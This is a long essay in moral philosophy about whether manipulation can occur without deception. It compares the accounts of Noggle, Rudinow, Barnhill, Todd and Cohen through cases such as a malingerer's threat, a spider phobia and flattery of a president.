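# Manipulation without deception

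## Persuasion, deception, coercion and what lies between them

Moral philosophers use "manipulation" to mean a way of getting another person to do something she was not already inclined to do, and the word usually implies criticism. An influencer tries to change what a target does. Much manipulation relies on lies, but some seems not to, as when a man flatters an insecure colleague, a child nags, or a mother reminds her daughter of everything she gave up for her. Non-deceptive manipulation, which does not work by causing a false belief, is harder to explain because, without a lie, it is not obvious what the target has to complain about.

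For a long time, philosophers discussed manipulation only in passing, mostly in medical ethics and other fields where consent matters. A patient's consent may not be valid if her doctor manipulated her into giving it. The debate has since spread to advertising, election campaigns and online services, but philosophers still do not agree on what manipulation is.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle uses an example to show the range of tactics that might count as manipulation. Tonya plans to do Y. Irving wants her to do X, but his reasons haven't persuaded her. He can still try many things short of force or coercion. He can charm her until she wants to please him, exaggerate the merits of X, or nag. He can make her feel guilty for preferring Y, play on some fear she has about it, or persuade her that her friends will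 scorn her for it, which most people would call peer pressure. He can make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his ("gaslighting"), or make her feel bad about herself and offer X as the cure ("negging"). Or he can let her know that if she does Y he will sulk or stop being her friend. Noggle grants that not everyone will count all of these as manipulation, and that details matter. If Y is seriously immoral, for example, making Tonya feel guilty about it may be fair.

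Irving's first attempt, which failed, was rational persuasion, in which the influencer offers what he takes to be good reasons and the target weighs them. In Todd's (2013) *Manipulation*, a charity worker does this by pointing out to a woman named Valerie her moral reasons to help people in need. If Irving had told Tonya that Y costs twice what it really does, he would have used deception, which is intentionally causing a false belief. Coercion is getting someone to comply by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Todd's example is a robber who makes Valerie choose between her money and her life. Philosophers dispute the exact conditions for coercion, in particular how bad an alternative must be to count as unacceptable, but some cases are clear. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, treats persuasion, deception and coercion as the three concepts among which manipulation has to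 be located.

Manipulation cannot be defined as whatever influence remains once persuasion, deception and coercion are set aside, because that would include too much. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview wants to make an impression. He is hardly offering the panel a reason to hire him, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he is like the rest of the year. Nor is he threatening anyone, and it would be a stretch to call the suit a lie. Yet few people would say that he manipulates the panel. Todd makes the same point about wearing cologne on a date, and Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, about asking someone out in a cute, flirtatious way. Using "manipulation" as a neutral word for all of this would still leave the original problem of saying what separates wearing the suit from sulking to get one's way. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online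 manipulation*, also object that a definition by subtraction is only as clear as the things subtracted, and that nobody understands coercion or persuasion very well either.

Todd tentatively suggests two reasons why wearing the cologne is innocent. The first is that people who agree to go on a date know that the other person will try to look and smell attractive, so they can hardly complain about it. The second is that the man isn't using any special knowledge of his date's psychology. If that matters, then some influence may be manipulative partly because of how closely it is tailored to the person being influenced.

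Which forms of influence are manipulative is a separate question from when and why manipulation is wrong. Noggle drew this distinction in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) and asked what is wrong with non-deceptive manipulation, if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to settling both questions by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, and his objection seems sound. As Jongepier and Klenk point out, if someone asks what is morally troubling about social media, the answer that it can be manipulative sounds informative. That answer would explain much less if "manipulative" only meant "influencing people in a bad way".

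The questions of what manipulation is and what makes it wrong do constrain each other, though. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, is committed to saying that it is wrong to wear a suit to a job interview to make a good impression. Theories of what makes manipulation wrong need a defensible account of what it is, and the best-known accounts tie it to deception or concealment.

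### Must manipulation be deceptive or hidden?

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended the link between manipulation and deception in his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*. As Noggle (2021) sets out his test in *Manipulation in Politics*, manipulation must be deceptive and must run contrary to the target's "putative will", meaning what she would have decided had the influencer left her alone. When Irving exaggerates the advantages of X and Tonya drops Y as a result, he meets both conditions. When he nags her into X, he acts against her putative will but does not deceive her, so by Goodin's test he has not manipulated her.

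Noggle supports this objection with the examples of nagging, peer pressure and the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential campaign, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. He sees nothing deceptive in the advertisement's appeal to fear. The advertisement is a less convincing example than nagging, since its voiceover also insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. A defender of Goodin could call that insinuation deceptive, but nagging involves nothing similar.

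A different proposal replaces deception with concealment. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, requires that the influencer change the target's values, choices or reasons by restricting or "structuring" her alternatives, and that he be the sort of agent whom people would normally hold responsible for the results. The target must also either not know or not understand how he is affecting her choices, a condition meant to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of power. He need not lie, since he may just withhold information. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), writing about online services, define manipulation more bluntly as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of.

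This covert-influence view has more in its favor than the familiar picture of the puppeteer. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects it but explains why it is attractive. Persuasion and coercion both have to happen in the open, since a robber gets nothing if Valerie does not hear the threat. Concealment would therefore distinguish manipulation from both. Without concealment, there seems to be no room left for manipulation. If Tonya sees exactly what Irving is doing and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what he has done to her. If she goes along unwillingly, his influence starts to look like coercion.

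People can manipulate each other openly. In one of Barnhill's cases, Janice has booked a holiday, and over a weekend her father Mike keeps telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. Barnhill observes that Janice may be "lucidly aware" of what her father is doing, and how, while the guilt still works on her. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, adds a case of flattery. Dan feels lazy, so he tells John that a maths problem is too hard for him but that John will surely solve it in no time. John knows that he has a weak spot for flattery, but he does the problem anyway. Moti Gorin gives a nastier example, which Klenk also uses. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps drinking in front of her and offering her drinks, without hiding that he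 wants her to relapse. Barnhill's diagnosis seems right that manipulators like to hide what they are doing because it helps them, but that manipulation doesn't require hiding.

Those who think manipulation requires concealment can answer that these open cases are something other than manipulation. Ware considers parents who say of a child that "he really knows how to manipulate both his parents". If they understood what the child was doing, Ware replies, they were perhaps blackmailed but not manipulated, and they are using the word to excuse something they should not have done. Radim Bělohrad, who has more recently defended the link between manipulation and deception, classes open cases as coercion, reasoning that if the target sees the influence and still cannot resist it, she has been coerced.

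Cohen gives several arguments against calling open manipulation coercion. Coercion normally excuses what a person does, but a divorce court would not excuse a husband who said he was coerced because he had been openly seduced. Pharmaceutical companies send attractive representatives to charm doctors, who know what is going on and still prescribe the drugs, but it would be absurd to say that this pleasant attention coerced them. Knowing about an influence also usually gives the target more control over her response. So if an open guilt trip counted as coercion, a secret one should count all the more, and hardly anything would be left to call manipulation rather than coercion.

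Ware's version is harder to refute because Ware and Cohen agree that a person who knowingly gives in remains responsible for what she does. Ware infers that nobody manipulated her. That follows only if manipulation has to reduce the target's responsibility, and it is not clear why it should. Janice can be responsible for her decision to cancel the trip and still have a fair complaint about how her father got her to make it.

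Jongepier and Klenk mention a smaller repair, which is to require only that the influencer intend to hide what he is doing, whether or not he succeeds. This counts the clumsy advertiser whose tricks everyone spots as a manipulator, but it still excludes the influencer who never tried to hide anything.

### Hidden intentions

Perhaps, then, manipulative influence can be open so long as its purpose stays hidden. Shakespeare's Othello knows that Iago is talking to him and that the talk affects him, but not that Iago means to destroy him. Bělohrad generalises from such cases and holds that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". In *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022), the political theorist Gregory Whitfield defends a related view, that manipulation uses methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable.

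Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for the view that manipulators must hide their intentions. A boy who asks for an ice cream fifteen times obviously wants an ice cream, and teenagers who press a friend to smoke want him to smoke. Whitfield sometimes retreats to the weaker requirement that the influencer could plausibly deny his intentions, but Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible it must be. The boy doesn't meet even this requirement, because he could not plausibly deny that he wants an ice cream.

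Bělohrad has a better reply. He argues that the test is whether the influencer could state his intentions outright and still succeed, even if a sharp target sometimes sees through him. Cohen doubts that this is the right test. A mother who merely announces that she could make her daughter feel guilty has not yet done anything to her. The influence comes from acting the part, and it may work even on a daughter who sees through the act. Cohen also brings up open-label placebos, which seem to help patients even when the doctor has told them what the pills are. They are an odd example, since nobody is trying to win a decision from the patient. The boy is a better one, because he can say "I am going to keep asking until you buy me one" and, if anything, be more effective for saying it.

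Some manipulation hides neither the influence nor the aim, and some is hidden without being deceptive. Barnhill describes a seller who bakes cookies before showing a house, knowing that the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. The cookies are real and no one has told the buyers anything false, but the buyers do not realise how the smell is affecting them. This is covert influence, meaning influence that the target does not notice or understand. Klenk notes that if "deception" includes leaving someone ignorant of one's aims or methods, all hidden influence is deceptive. Under the narrower definition of intentionally causing a false belief, hidden influence need not be deceptive.

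Even the narrower definition leaves cases on which reasonable people could disagree. In one of Cohen's, Nicole knows that her neighbour Isaac, once a proud carpenter, has felt worthless since his stroke. She needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but she asks Isaac to make it because she wants to cheer him up. As she expected, he assumes that she is asking for help, when she is in fact trying to help him. By the bare definition this is deception. Cohen argues that it isn't, because keeping quiet about one's motives deceives only where the other person has a clear claim to be told them, and neighbours have no such claim on each other.

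It matters less for Janice, or for the boy and his ice cream, because nothing is concealed from them on any reading. If these are cases of manipulation, something other than deception or secrecy must make them so, and philosophers have offered two main explanations. On the weakness account, which goes back to a definition Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, non-deceptive influence is manipulative when it plays on a supposed weakness of the target, a disposition that makes her likely to respond worse than she should by some standard. On the pressure account, it is enough that the influencer makes refusing disadvantageous or unpleasant for her, without going as far as coercion.

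## Rudinow's malingerer and pressure aimed at a weakness

Rudinow set out his definition in *Manipulation* (*Ethics*, July 1978). Later writers keep returning to its case of Smith, who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. He tells the admitting officer that he has had another terrible fight with his wife, and that if she doesn't admit him he will end up drunk and brawling, and then in the emergency ward or in jail. She turns him away because the clinic is already overburdened. Smith answers that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who say they "talked him down" and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the hospital's rules require her to admit him once the police ask.

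In the passage that Noggle quotes, Rudinow finds it "intuitively beyond question" that Smith has manipulated both the police and the admitting officer. Deception explains the case of the police, since Smith makes them believe that he might kill himself and they act on that belief. But the officer believes nothing false. Smith told her beforehand what he was going to do, and she does what he wants anyway. If Rudinow is right about her, a definition of manipulation has to cover people who know what the manipulator is doing.

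### Why Rudinow dropped pressure

Rudinow thought that a lie can change someone's behaviour without being manipulation. In his example, a man at a fork in the road deliberately sends people who ask for Pinsk to Minsk. Todd, who retells it, adds that the man might get a dollar for every car that ends up there. The man lies to the travellers and changes where they go, but he doesn't seem to manipulate them. Rudinow's reason is that the man leaves their goal unchanged. They still want to get to Pinsk, and he uses that wish to send them the wrong way.

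Barnhill explains that this verdict rests on Rudinow's distinction between "simple" and "complex" motivation. Rudinow calls a belief a motivation if it is part of an acceptable explanation of why someone acts as she does. An influencer engages in simple motivation when he works with the goals his target already has, and in complex motivation when he presumes that his actions will alter those goals. Only complex motivation can be manipulation, and the man at the fork engages only in simple motivation.

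Todd doubts that a change of goal makes the difference. Suppose the man says instead that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk, so the travellers should go to Minsk. He then seems to have changed their goal by deceiving them. Yet when they learn the truth, they will probably say that he duped them, not that he manipulated them. Rudinow could reply that their real goal was whatever they meant to do in Pinsk, and that Minsk is only the next best place to do it. But then the test depends on how one describes a goal, and one can describe almost any change of plan as serving a goal the person already had.

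Noggle rejected the verdict in *Manipulative Actions*. He argued that a liar manipulates the target by trying to make her beliefs false, and therefore worse. Barnhill, like Rudinow, is reluctant to call a plain lie manipulation. Most English speakers would probably agree with them about the fork in the road example, though perhaps without much conviction.

Deception is not sufficient for manipulation, and the case of the admitting officer suggests that it is not necessary either. On Rudinow's first definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, someone attempts to manipulate a target if and only if he attempts to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness of hers. The definition is attractive because it covers a range of cases. The police use deception, and Smith's scene on the tower looks like pressure on the officer. A compliment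 to a vain man plays on a weakness, even if it is neither a lie nor a threat.

Not all pressure is manipulative, however. A landlord who says he will raise the rent unless his tenant signs for two years puts pressure on her. If she works out the costs and signs, they have struck a bargain, and it would be strange to call this manipulation. Rudinow added that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer directs it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. He therefore dropped pressure from the list, since the clause about weakness covered it.

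One can reconstruct the reasoning by asking why the influencer expects his pressure to work. If he threatens something so terrible that nobody could reasonably hold out, he is coercing her, and the word "coercion" is enough to describe what he does. If most people would ignore the threat, he must have some reason to think that she won't. The landlord expects his pressure to work because his terms are worth accepting, whereas a manipulator expects it to work because he thinks his target's ability to resist is defective in some way.

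Rudinow's account leaves out some people one might want to count as manipulators. The mother of the boy who asks fifteen times for an ice cream may calmly decide that a quiet afternoon is worth buying him one. She shows no weakness in doing so, and he may not think she has one. Rudinow would have to treat him like the landlord, but many parents would say that the boy was manipulating her, and on the pressure account they would be right.

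The final definition, which Barnhill gives in full, combines the requirement about goals with the shorter list. Someone attempts to manipulate a target if and only if he attempts the complex motivation of her behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The definition is of an attempt, which helps explain the word "supposed". A man who flatters a colleague because he thinks she is vain has tried to manipulate her even if she turns out to be merely polite.

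Rudinow also describes a case in which nobody deceives anyone. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game, and he hasn't spent an evening at home in two weeks. His wife appears in a see-through nightie and nibbles his ear. Jones protests that he will miss his game, and that she isn't really interested in sex, since they have been having more of it lately than ever. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying home. She admits it at once and adds that he knows as well as she does how often they have had sex.

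Barnhill agrees with Rudinow that this is manipulation, because Jones's wife targets a bodily desire that people commonly consider a weakness. Whether they are right is, she says, a separate question. A "supposed" weakness can therefore be one that people commonly suppose, as well as one that the wife supposes her husband to have. On either reading, weakness explains the case better than pressure does. Jones's wife tempts him but doesn't threaten him, and if he goes out he will be no worse off than if she had stayed in the kitchen. A definition that mentioned only deception and pressure would struggle to cover this.

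### A threat that frightens only one person

Suppose a man tells his colleague Clara that he will let a harmless spider loose in her office unless she takes his weekend shift. Most people would tell him to go ahead, but he knows Clara has a phobia of spiders, and she takes the shift. He has not deceived her, because he would have released the spider. Has he manipulated her or coerced her?

According to Blumenthal-Barby's *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012), bioethicists usually reserve "coercion" for irresistible threats and classify anything between that and rational persuasion as manipulation. Clara can't resist the threat of the spider, but nearly everyone else would find it trivial, so whether it counts as coercion or manipulation depends on whose resistance is the standard.

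Todd describes coercion from the target's side, saying that a coercer tries to present her with considerations that "she will regard as irresistibly compelling" compliance. By that standard, Clara's colleague has coerced her. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver set a more demanding standard in a 1992 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that coercion requires incentives so strong that it would be "unreasonable to expect any rational person" to refuse. Someone whose influence falls short of that is manipulative when he stops trying to convince his target in good faith and deliberately puts pressure on "what he presumes to be the manipulable features" of her motivation. A rational person without the phobia would let the colleague release his spider, so on their view he has manipulated Clara but not coerced her.

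Todd's standard has some merit, since Clara may be no more able to refuse than someone with a gun to her head. If the man had made her sign a false report, people who understood her phobia would be inclined to excuse her. But Rudinow can't adopt this standard, because he counts pressure as manipulative when the influencer thinks a weakness will leave the target unable to resist. If the target's own inability to resist were enough for coercion, every successful case of this kind would be coercion, and the weakness clause would have no threats left to cover. The weakness account therefore needs a standard like Kligman and Culver's, which measures a threat by what people in general could withstand.

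That standard has its own difficulty, because a rational person might have a phobia. Clara may know that the spider is harmless and also that she will spend the afternoon in terror if it is in the room. Giving up a weekend to avoid that terror could be as sensible as paying to replace a flickering light that brings on migraines. If "any rational person" includes a rational person with Clara's phobia in Clara's office, the man may be coercing her after all. Kligman and Culver's word "any" suggests that they mean a threat that would move everyone, including people who don't mind spiders, and on that reading the case is manipulation. Clara's weakness is a fear out of proportion to the spider, but giving in may be a good decision for a person with that fear.

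The size of the demand also matters. If the man wanted Clara's life savings and she handed them over, the decision itself would look like a mistake, and it would be much more natural to say that her phobia had overridden her judgment.

Rudinow's notion of motivation makes the phobia even more awkward for his definition of manipulation. Barnhill suggests that this notion could exclude bullying from the definition. If someone gives in to a bully irrationally, the bullying is not an acceptable explanation of what she did, so the bully has influenced her behaviour without motivating it. But if that is true of irrational fear caused by a bully, it should also be true of irrational fear caused by a spider. The man would then not have motivated Clara, so by Rudinow's definition he could not have manipulated her. To avoid this, Rudinow would need a sense of "acceptable" that covers acting from a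 phobia but not giving in irrationally to a bully.

Kligman and Culver avoid this problem because they refer to manipulable features rather than weaknesses. Suppose a man brings his small children along when he asks his sister for a loan, because he knows how fond of them she is. Her fondness is not a defect, but he is using it to influence her. Kligman and Culver can call that manipulative. Rudinow would have to say either that her affection is a weakness or that her brother is not manipulating her. But the broader phrase explains very little, because understanding manipulation also requires knowing what makes a feature manipulable.

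### The officer's missing weakness

It is hard to see how Rudinow's final definition covers the admitting officer, who is one of the people he says Smith manipulated. Nothing in the story suggests that she is timid, vain or prone to guilt. She follows a rule that requires the clinic to take people when the police ask. The rule seems sensible, because police who have just talked a man down from a water tower should not have to argue for his admission.

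Given the rule, she responds correctly. A weakness is supposed to make someone respond worse than she should, so calling her obedience to the rule a weakness doesn't save the definition. A man who has a heart attack and calls an ambulance also relies on the crew's duty to come, and nobody would say he is playing on their weakness.

A better defence is that Rudinow's definition requires only "means of deception" and does not specify whom the influencer deceives. Smith gets his way with the officer by fooling the police, which may be enough. But suppose he tells the police exactly why he climbed the tower, and they have orders to bring in anyone they find there. He then deceives nobody, and the officer is in the same position as before. If he manipulated her in Rudinow's version, he seems to have manipulated her in this one.

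The requirement about goals also causes trouble. The officer meant to follow the clinic's rules before Smith arrived, and Smith exploited that aim much as the man at the fork exploited the travellers' wish to reach Pinsk. Reclassifying the case as coercion does not help either. When Smith threatened to make a scene, the officer let him walk out, and she admitted him only after he had carried out the threat and the rule applied.

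In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle denied that this is manipulation. He preferred "maneuvering", or perhaps "railroading", because Smith changes the officer's circumstances and not the officer. He compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. This describes what happens to the officer very well, but Noggle applied it to Rudinow's cases in general, which is unfair to Rudinow because Smith does work on the minds of the police and Jones's wife works on Jones.

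By 2021 Noggle was willing to call both "manipulation". He calls it psychological when the influencer changes the target's state of mind, as Smith does with the police, and situational when the influencer arranges circumstances to get what he wants, as Smith does with the officer. Situational manipulation is common in politics. The political scientist William Riker called it "heresthetic" in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". Legislators who oppose a bill may attach an amendment so unappealing that the bill's own supporters vote against the bill. A party may redraw electoral districts to pack its opponents' voters into a few of them.

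Noggle points out that these two tactics work differently. The amendment gets legislators to change their votes, which may be rational given what the bill now contains. Redrawing the districts can change the result without changing anyone's vote. Smith's scene resembles the amendment, because the officer still has to make the decision, but Smith has arranged things so that only one decision is open to her.

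In *Politics and Manipulation* (1995), the philosopher Claudia Mills makes a similar distinction, between changing the external, objective features of someone's choice and changing its internal, subjective ones. She uses "manipulation" only for certain morally problematic cases of the internal kind. In her usage, Smith manipulates the police but not the officer.

Emotional blackmail is hard to classify as internal or external influence. When Irving tells Tonya that he will stop being her friend if she does Y, he changes her objective situation, because she can no longer do Y and keep the friendship. His influence is therefore external by Mills's criterion. Iago's is internal, because he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious in order to change Othello's beliefs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Irving seems to tamper with Tonya's mind at least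 as directly as Iago does with Othello's.

Barnhill's version of the distinction handles this better. It depends on how good the target's response is. An influencer manipulates a person if he makes her respond less well than she ideally would, even if he does it by changing her surroundings, like the seller who fills the house with the smell of cookies. He manipulates a situation if he changes it so that the response he wants becomes the ideal one. Her example is a couple discussing whether to go camping. One is against it, so the other calls out to ask the children who wants to go. They cheer, and the reluctant parent agrees rather than disappoint them.

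By this test, whether Irving's threat manipulates Tonya or only her situation depends on why she gives in, even if his words are the same. If she values the friendship and doesn't much care about Y, giving in may be sensible, and he has manipulated her situation. If she gives in because she can't bear anyone's disapproval, he has manipulated her. That seems a fair description of emotional blackmail, which sometimes works on people who have no such weakness.

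Like the reluctant parent, the admitting officer does what is best in a situation that someone else has rigged. The weakness account doesn't cover them because it explains manipulation by the target's tendency to respond badly, and they respond well. Barnhill admits that she has no account that covers both kinds of case and sets the camping trip aside. A defender of Rudinow could set the officer aside too, but would then have to give up half of what Rudinow said about his own best-known case.

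### What the two halves share

Even for the remaining cases, Rudinow's definition is that the influencer either deceives or plays on a weakness. Several later philosophers have also given either-or definitions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that these handle the variety of manipulative tactics far better than a definition in terms of trickery or pressure alone. The objection is that they leave it unclear why one word should cover both halves. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle calls it puzzling that things as different as trickery and pressure could be instances of the same phenomenon. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, makes a similar complaint about analyses that list several distinct norms a manipulator might violate.

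A definition can use "or" if we can say what its two halves have in common, as we can when we define a sibling as a brother or a sister. Rudinow's final definition partly meets this condition, since in both halves the influencer sets out to change the target's goals. But so does a charity worker who gives Valerie good reasons to care about people she had never thought about. A change of goals therefore can't explain why deceiving someone and playing on her weakness both count as manipulation while reasoning with her does not.

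Another possibility is that deception plays on a weakness, the tendency to believe what people say. That would make the two kinds of manipulation one, but it unfairly treats the police's trust as a weakness. They believed what a man on a water tower told them, and not believing him would have been a worse failing. Perhaps manipulation comes in two forms, though the Stanford Encyclopedia advises accepting that only after a serious search for something they share. Noggle proposes that they share a mistake by the target, which in cases of pressure is acting against her own judgment. Barnhill looks for the shared feature in weakness, and tries to define the manipulation of persons without a separate clause for deception.

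## A flattered president and the use of personal weakness

Colin Powell, then secretary of state, reportedly told a friend that it was easy to play on President George W. Bush's wish to look like a man who makes hard choices, and that Vice President Dick Cheney "knew exactly how to push all his buttons". The journalist Jane Mayer relates this in *The Dark Side*, her book on the Bush administration's war on terror. Barnhill built a series of cases on Powell's remark. She stresses that all of them are fictional and that even the first is only loosely based on the report.

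In that first case, Bush is unsure about Cheney's proposals to torture prisoners at Guantanamo, tap phones without court approval and invade Iraq. Cheney tells him that he is "the kind of man who makes the tough decisions", unlike people who worry too much about being popular. The fictional Bush is insecure and needs to think of himself as a tough guy, so he approves the policies. In the second case, he is unsure about the same policies, but his political adviser Karl Rove tells him that decisions that look tough will make him more popular and ensure his re-election. Rove believes this, and Bush approves the policies because he wants to be re-elected. Barnhill concludes that Cheney manipulates Bush and Rove doesn't.

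Bush decides on the same policies in both cases. Cheney may mean every word, so honesty need not be the difference either. But even if Bush is brave, that is no reason to torture anyone, and a brave man could just as well refuse. Rove at least connects the decision to something Bush wants, which is to win an election. That is a terrible reason to invade a country, but Bush can weigh it against other considerations or ask a pollster whether Rove is right. Cheney's flattery works by making refusal feel like cowardice, which is hard to bear for a man who doubts his own courage.

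### Noggle's levers

Barnhill explains the difference by revising a theory that Noggle proposed in *Manipulative Actions*. Noggle compares a manipulator to someone who operates another person's three "psychological levers": belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only if it is relevant to her situation. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the circumstances and draw her attention to what matters in them. According to Noggle, someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

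This covers lies, since a liar tries to give someone a false belief, but it also covers influence without falsehood. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread, both statements are true. Satan is trying to make a desire stronger than Christ's own reasons support. In another of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, so Hansel, who wants Chinese, sulks. Gretel already knows what he prefers, and he is using her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should on her night.

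Noggle doesn't think that working on someone's feelings is manipulative in itself. If a man vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that his listener will feel as sad as he thinks their suffering warrants, he is moving her towards the ideal, and Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". Two of Barnhill's cases support him. A baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will bring in customers does not manipulate them, since the smell is a good motive for buying cookies. But it is a poor motive for buying a house, so a seller who bakes cookies before a viewing does manipulate the buyers.

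People disagree about how much sadness or anger a situation calls for, so the theory has to specify whose ideals count. Noggle chose the influencer's. A liar says what he believes to be false, and Noggle wanted manipulation to work the same way, so that people could tell whether they themselves were manipulating someone. On this view, a child who sulks because he sincerely thinks he deserves more attention isn't acting manipulatively.

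Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, tests Noggle's standard with a man named Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal condition whenever they serve his interests. Egon can lie to people and play on their fears without trying to move them away from what he considers ideal for them, so by Noggle's standard he isn't manipulating them. But if, in a moment of weakness, he treats someone honestly and kindly against his principles, the standard implies that he is manipulating her. Egon is far-fetched, but Werner points out that he is an extreme case of a common bias. Selfish people often persuade themselves that what suits them is good for others, and it would be strange if that made them less manipulative.

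### Why self-interest comes in

Barnhill thinks Noggle is substantially right but that his theory covers too much. Suppose a father secretly gives his daughter ecstasy so she will agree to cancel a trip. He has made her emotions and reasoning less than ideal, but Barnhill would not call drugging someone manipulation. She therefore requires the influence to be "direct". She admits that the word is imprecise, since it has to exclude the drug but include the smell of cookies.

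She also excludes lying and intimidation. In her example of intimidation, two shoppers grab the same coat from a $10 rack, and one glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't believe he will hurt her but lets go anyway. Barnhill has no principle that rules this out, so she adds an exception, which she concedes readers may find ad hoc. Someone who thinks pressure short of coercion is enough for manipulation would see no need for the exception.

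Barnhill's main objection to Noggle comes from the re-election case. A president who would start a war to keep his job has too much ambition and too little guilt and compassion. Barnhill stipulates that Rove knows this, so he is deliberately encouraging a motive he considers excessive. Noggle's theory counts this as manipulation, but to Barnhill it looks like information and advice, and she suspects the reason has something to do with Bush's self-interest.

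The simplest proposal is that manipulation must lead the target to act against her own interests. Barnhill rejects it with the example of a heart patient who stubbornly refuses his medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. In Barnhill's view, the nurse has manipulated him even though the medicine is good for him.

Barnhill next considers whether an influencer is free to increase someone's self-interested motivation as much as he likes. In a third presidential case, Rove worries that Bush doesn't want re-election enough. Bush went to Yale and feels an intense competitive malice towards Princeton graduates, so Rove reminds him that his likely opponent went to Princeton. Barnhill is ambivalent about whether this is manipulation. If the malice is cold, a settled part of Bush's character that he keeps under control, Rove doesn't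 seem to manipulate him by appealing to it. If it is a hot emotion that Bush can't fully control, Rove does manipulate him. She explains that cold malice usually serves a person's interests and hot malice usually doesn't. On her view, an influencer therefore manipulates someone when he makes her fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically bad for her.

A simpler explanation of both verdicts could be that Bush can decide whether to act on malice he controls. Barnhill's last presidential case seems to count against that. Rove is now secretly working for the opponent, and he mentions Princeton so that Bush will show his cold malice in a debate and put voters off. Barnhill thinks this is manipulative even though Bush controls the emotion, so she adds an alternative condition, that the response is likely to be bad for him in the present context. But Rove is also pretending to be a loyal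 adviser, and that deception may be what makes the case seem manipulative. A cleaner test would have the opponent openly goad Bush on stage.

In her 2012 draft, Barnhill concludes that manipulation is intentionally and directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the manipulator's ideals for them, in ways that are typically bad for her or likely to be in the circumstances. Her definition in the 2014 chapter *What Is Manipulation?*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is nearly the same but leaves out "intentionally" and no longer specifies that the ideals are the manipulator's. According to the encyclopedia, she found ordinary usage inconsistent about whose ideals matter. Gerald Harrison's 2015 review of the book quotes her as saying that whether manipulation has to be intentional "depends upon who you ask".

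With the broader wording, Barnhill can say that Egon manipulates people, since those he influences fall short of sound ideals even if they meet his. But a sincere influencer with mistaken ideals may now be a manipulator too. Werner reads the chapter's account as a hybrid of the influencer's ideals and the target's objective interests. He thinks hybrids are more promising than a purely objective standard, under which a person could manipulate a friend by moving her towards something that both of them, after careful thought, believe is best for her.

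The nurse's case still needs explaining, because the medicine is good for the patient. Harrison suggests that taking the medicine is in the patient's interest, but being the kind of man who takes it only when someone flirts with him is not. That fits Barnhill's wording, which concerns how the patient falls short rather than the outcome.

### From self-interest to weakness

Barnhill finds this definition cumbersome and far from what people usually mean when they complain of manipulation, so she restates it using Rudinow's idea of playing on a weakness. She defines a weakness as any feature of someone's character or psychology that tends to make their responses less than ideal, in ways that are usually bad for them. Manipulative flattery plays on vanity, gullibility or insecurity, and Cheney's flattery plays on Bush's need to feel tough.

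Barnhill adds the idea of a contextual weakness, a trait that is usually harmless or even useful but is a liability in the circumstances. Bush's cold malice is one in front of voters who will dislike it. An influencer can also create a contextual weakness. In a case Barnhill adapts from Goodin, a member of Congress gives a speech about a spending bill, full of acronyms and government programmes that most citizens have never heard of. Then she holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and says that if the bill passes, "the economy tanks". Her confused listeners seize on the chart because it seems to make sense of everything else. Looking for a pattern in a mass of information is normally a good habit, but she has designed the speech so that the habit misleads them.

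### Does the weakness have to be personal?

Cheney's approach would fail with a president who was secure about his courage, so it depends on a weakness particular to Bush, whereas most people like the smell of baking. Todd suggests that influence may count as manipulation only if it draws on special knowledge of the target's situation or psychology. He thinks sending travellers to the wrong town is not sophisticated enough, because it relies only on the general tendency to trust strangers. He says much the same about marketing. Advertisers usually know only general facts about human psychology and aim at whole groups, which may be why some people find certain advertising objectionable without calling it manipulation.

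Barnhill's house seller is a counterexample if she is right about him. He knows nothing about the buyers except that they can smell. Special knowledge also can't explain the difference between him and the baker, because both rely on the same fact about people. Barnhill accepts that some manipulation is intricate and plays on the details of one personality, as Cheney's does, but she thinks some of it is blunt and works on almost anyone.

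Todd could reply that the seller, like the man who wears cologne on a date, is only following the accepted rules of the encounter, since buyers know that sellers try to make their houses attractive. This reply is reasonable for the cookies, which few buyers would complain about. It is much less convincing for the speech in Congress, which also exploits a general tendency but which no accepted rule permits.

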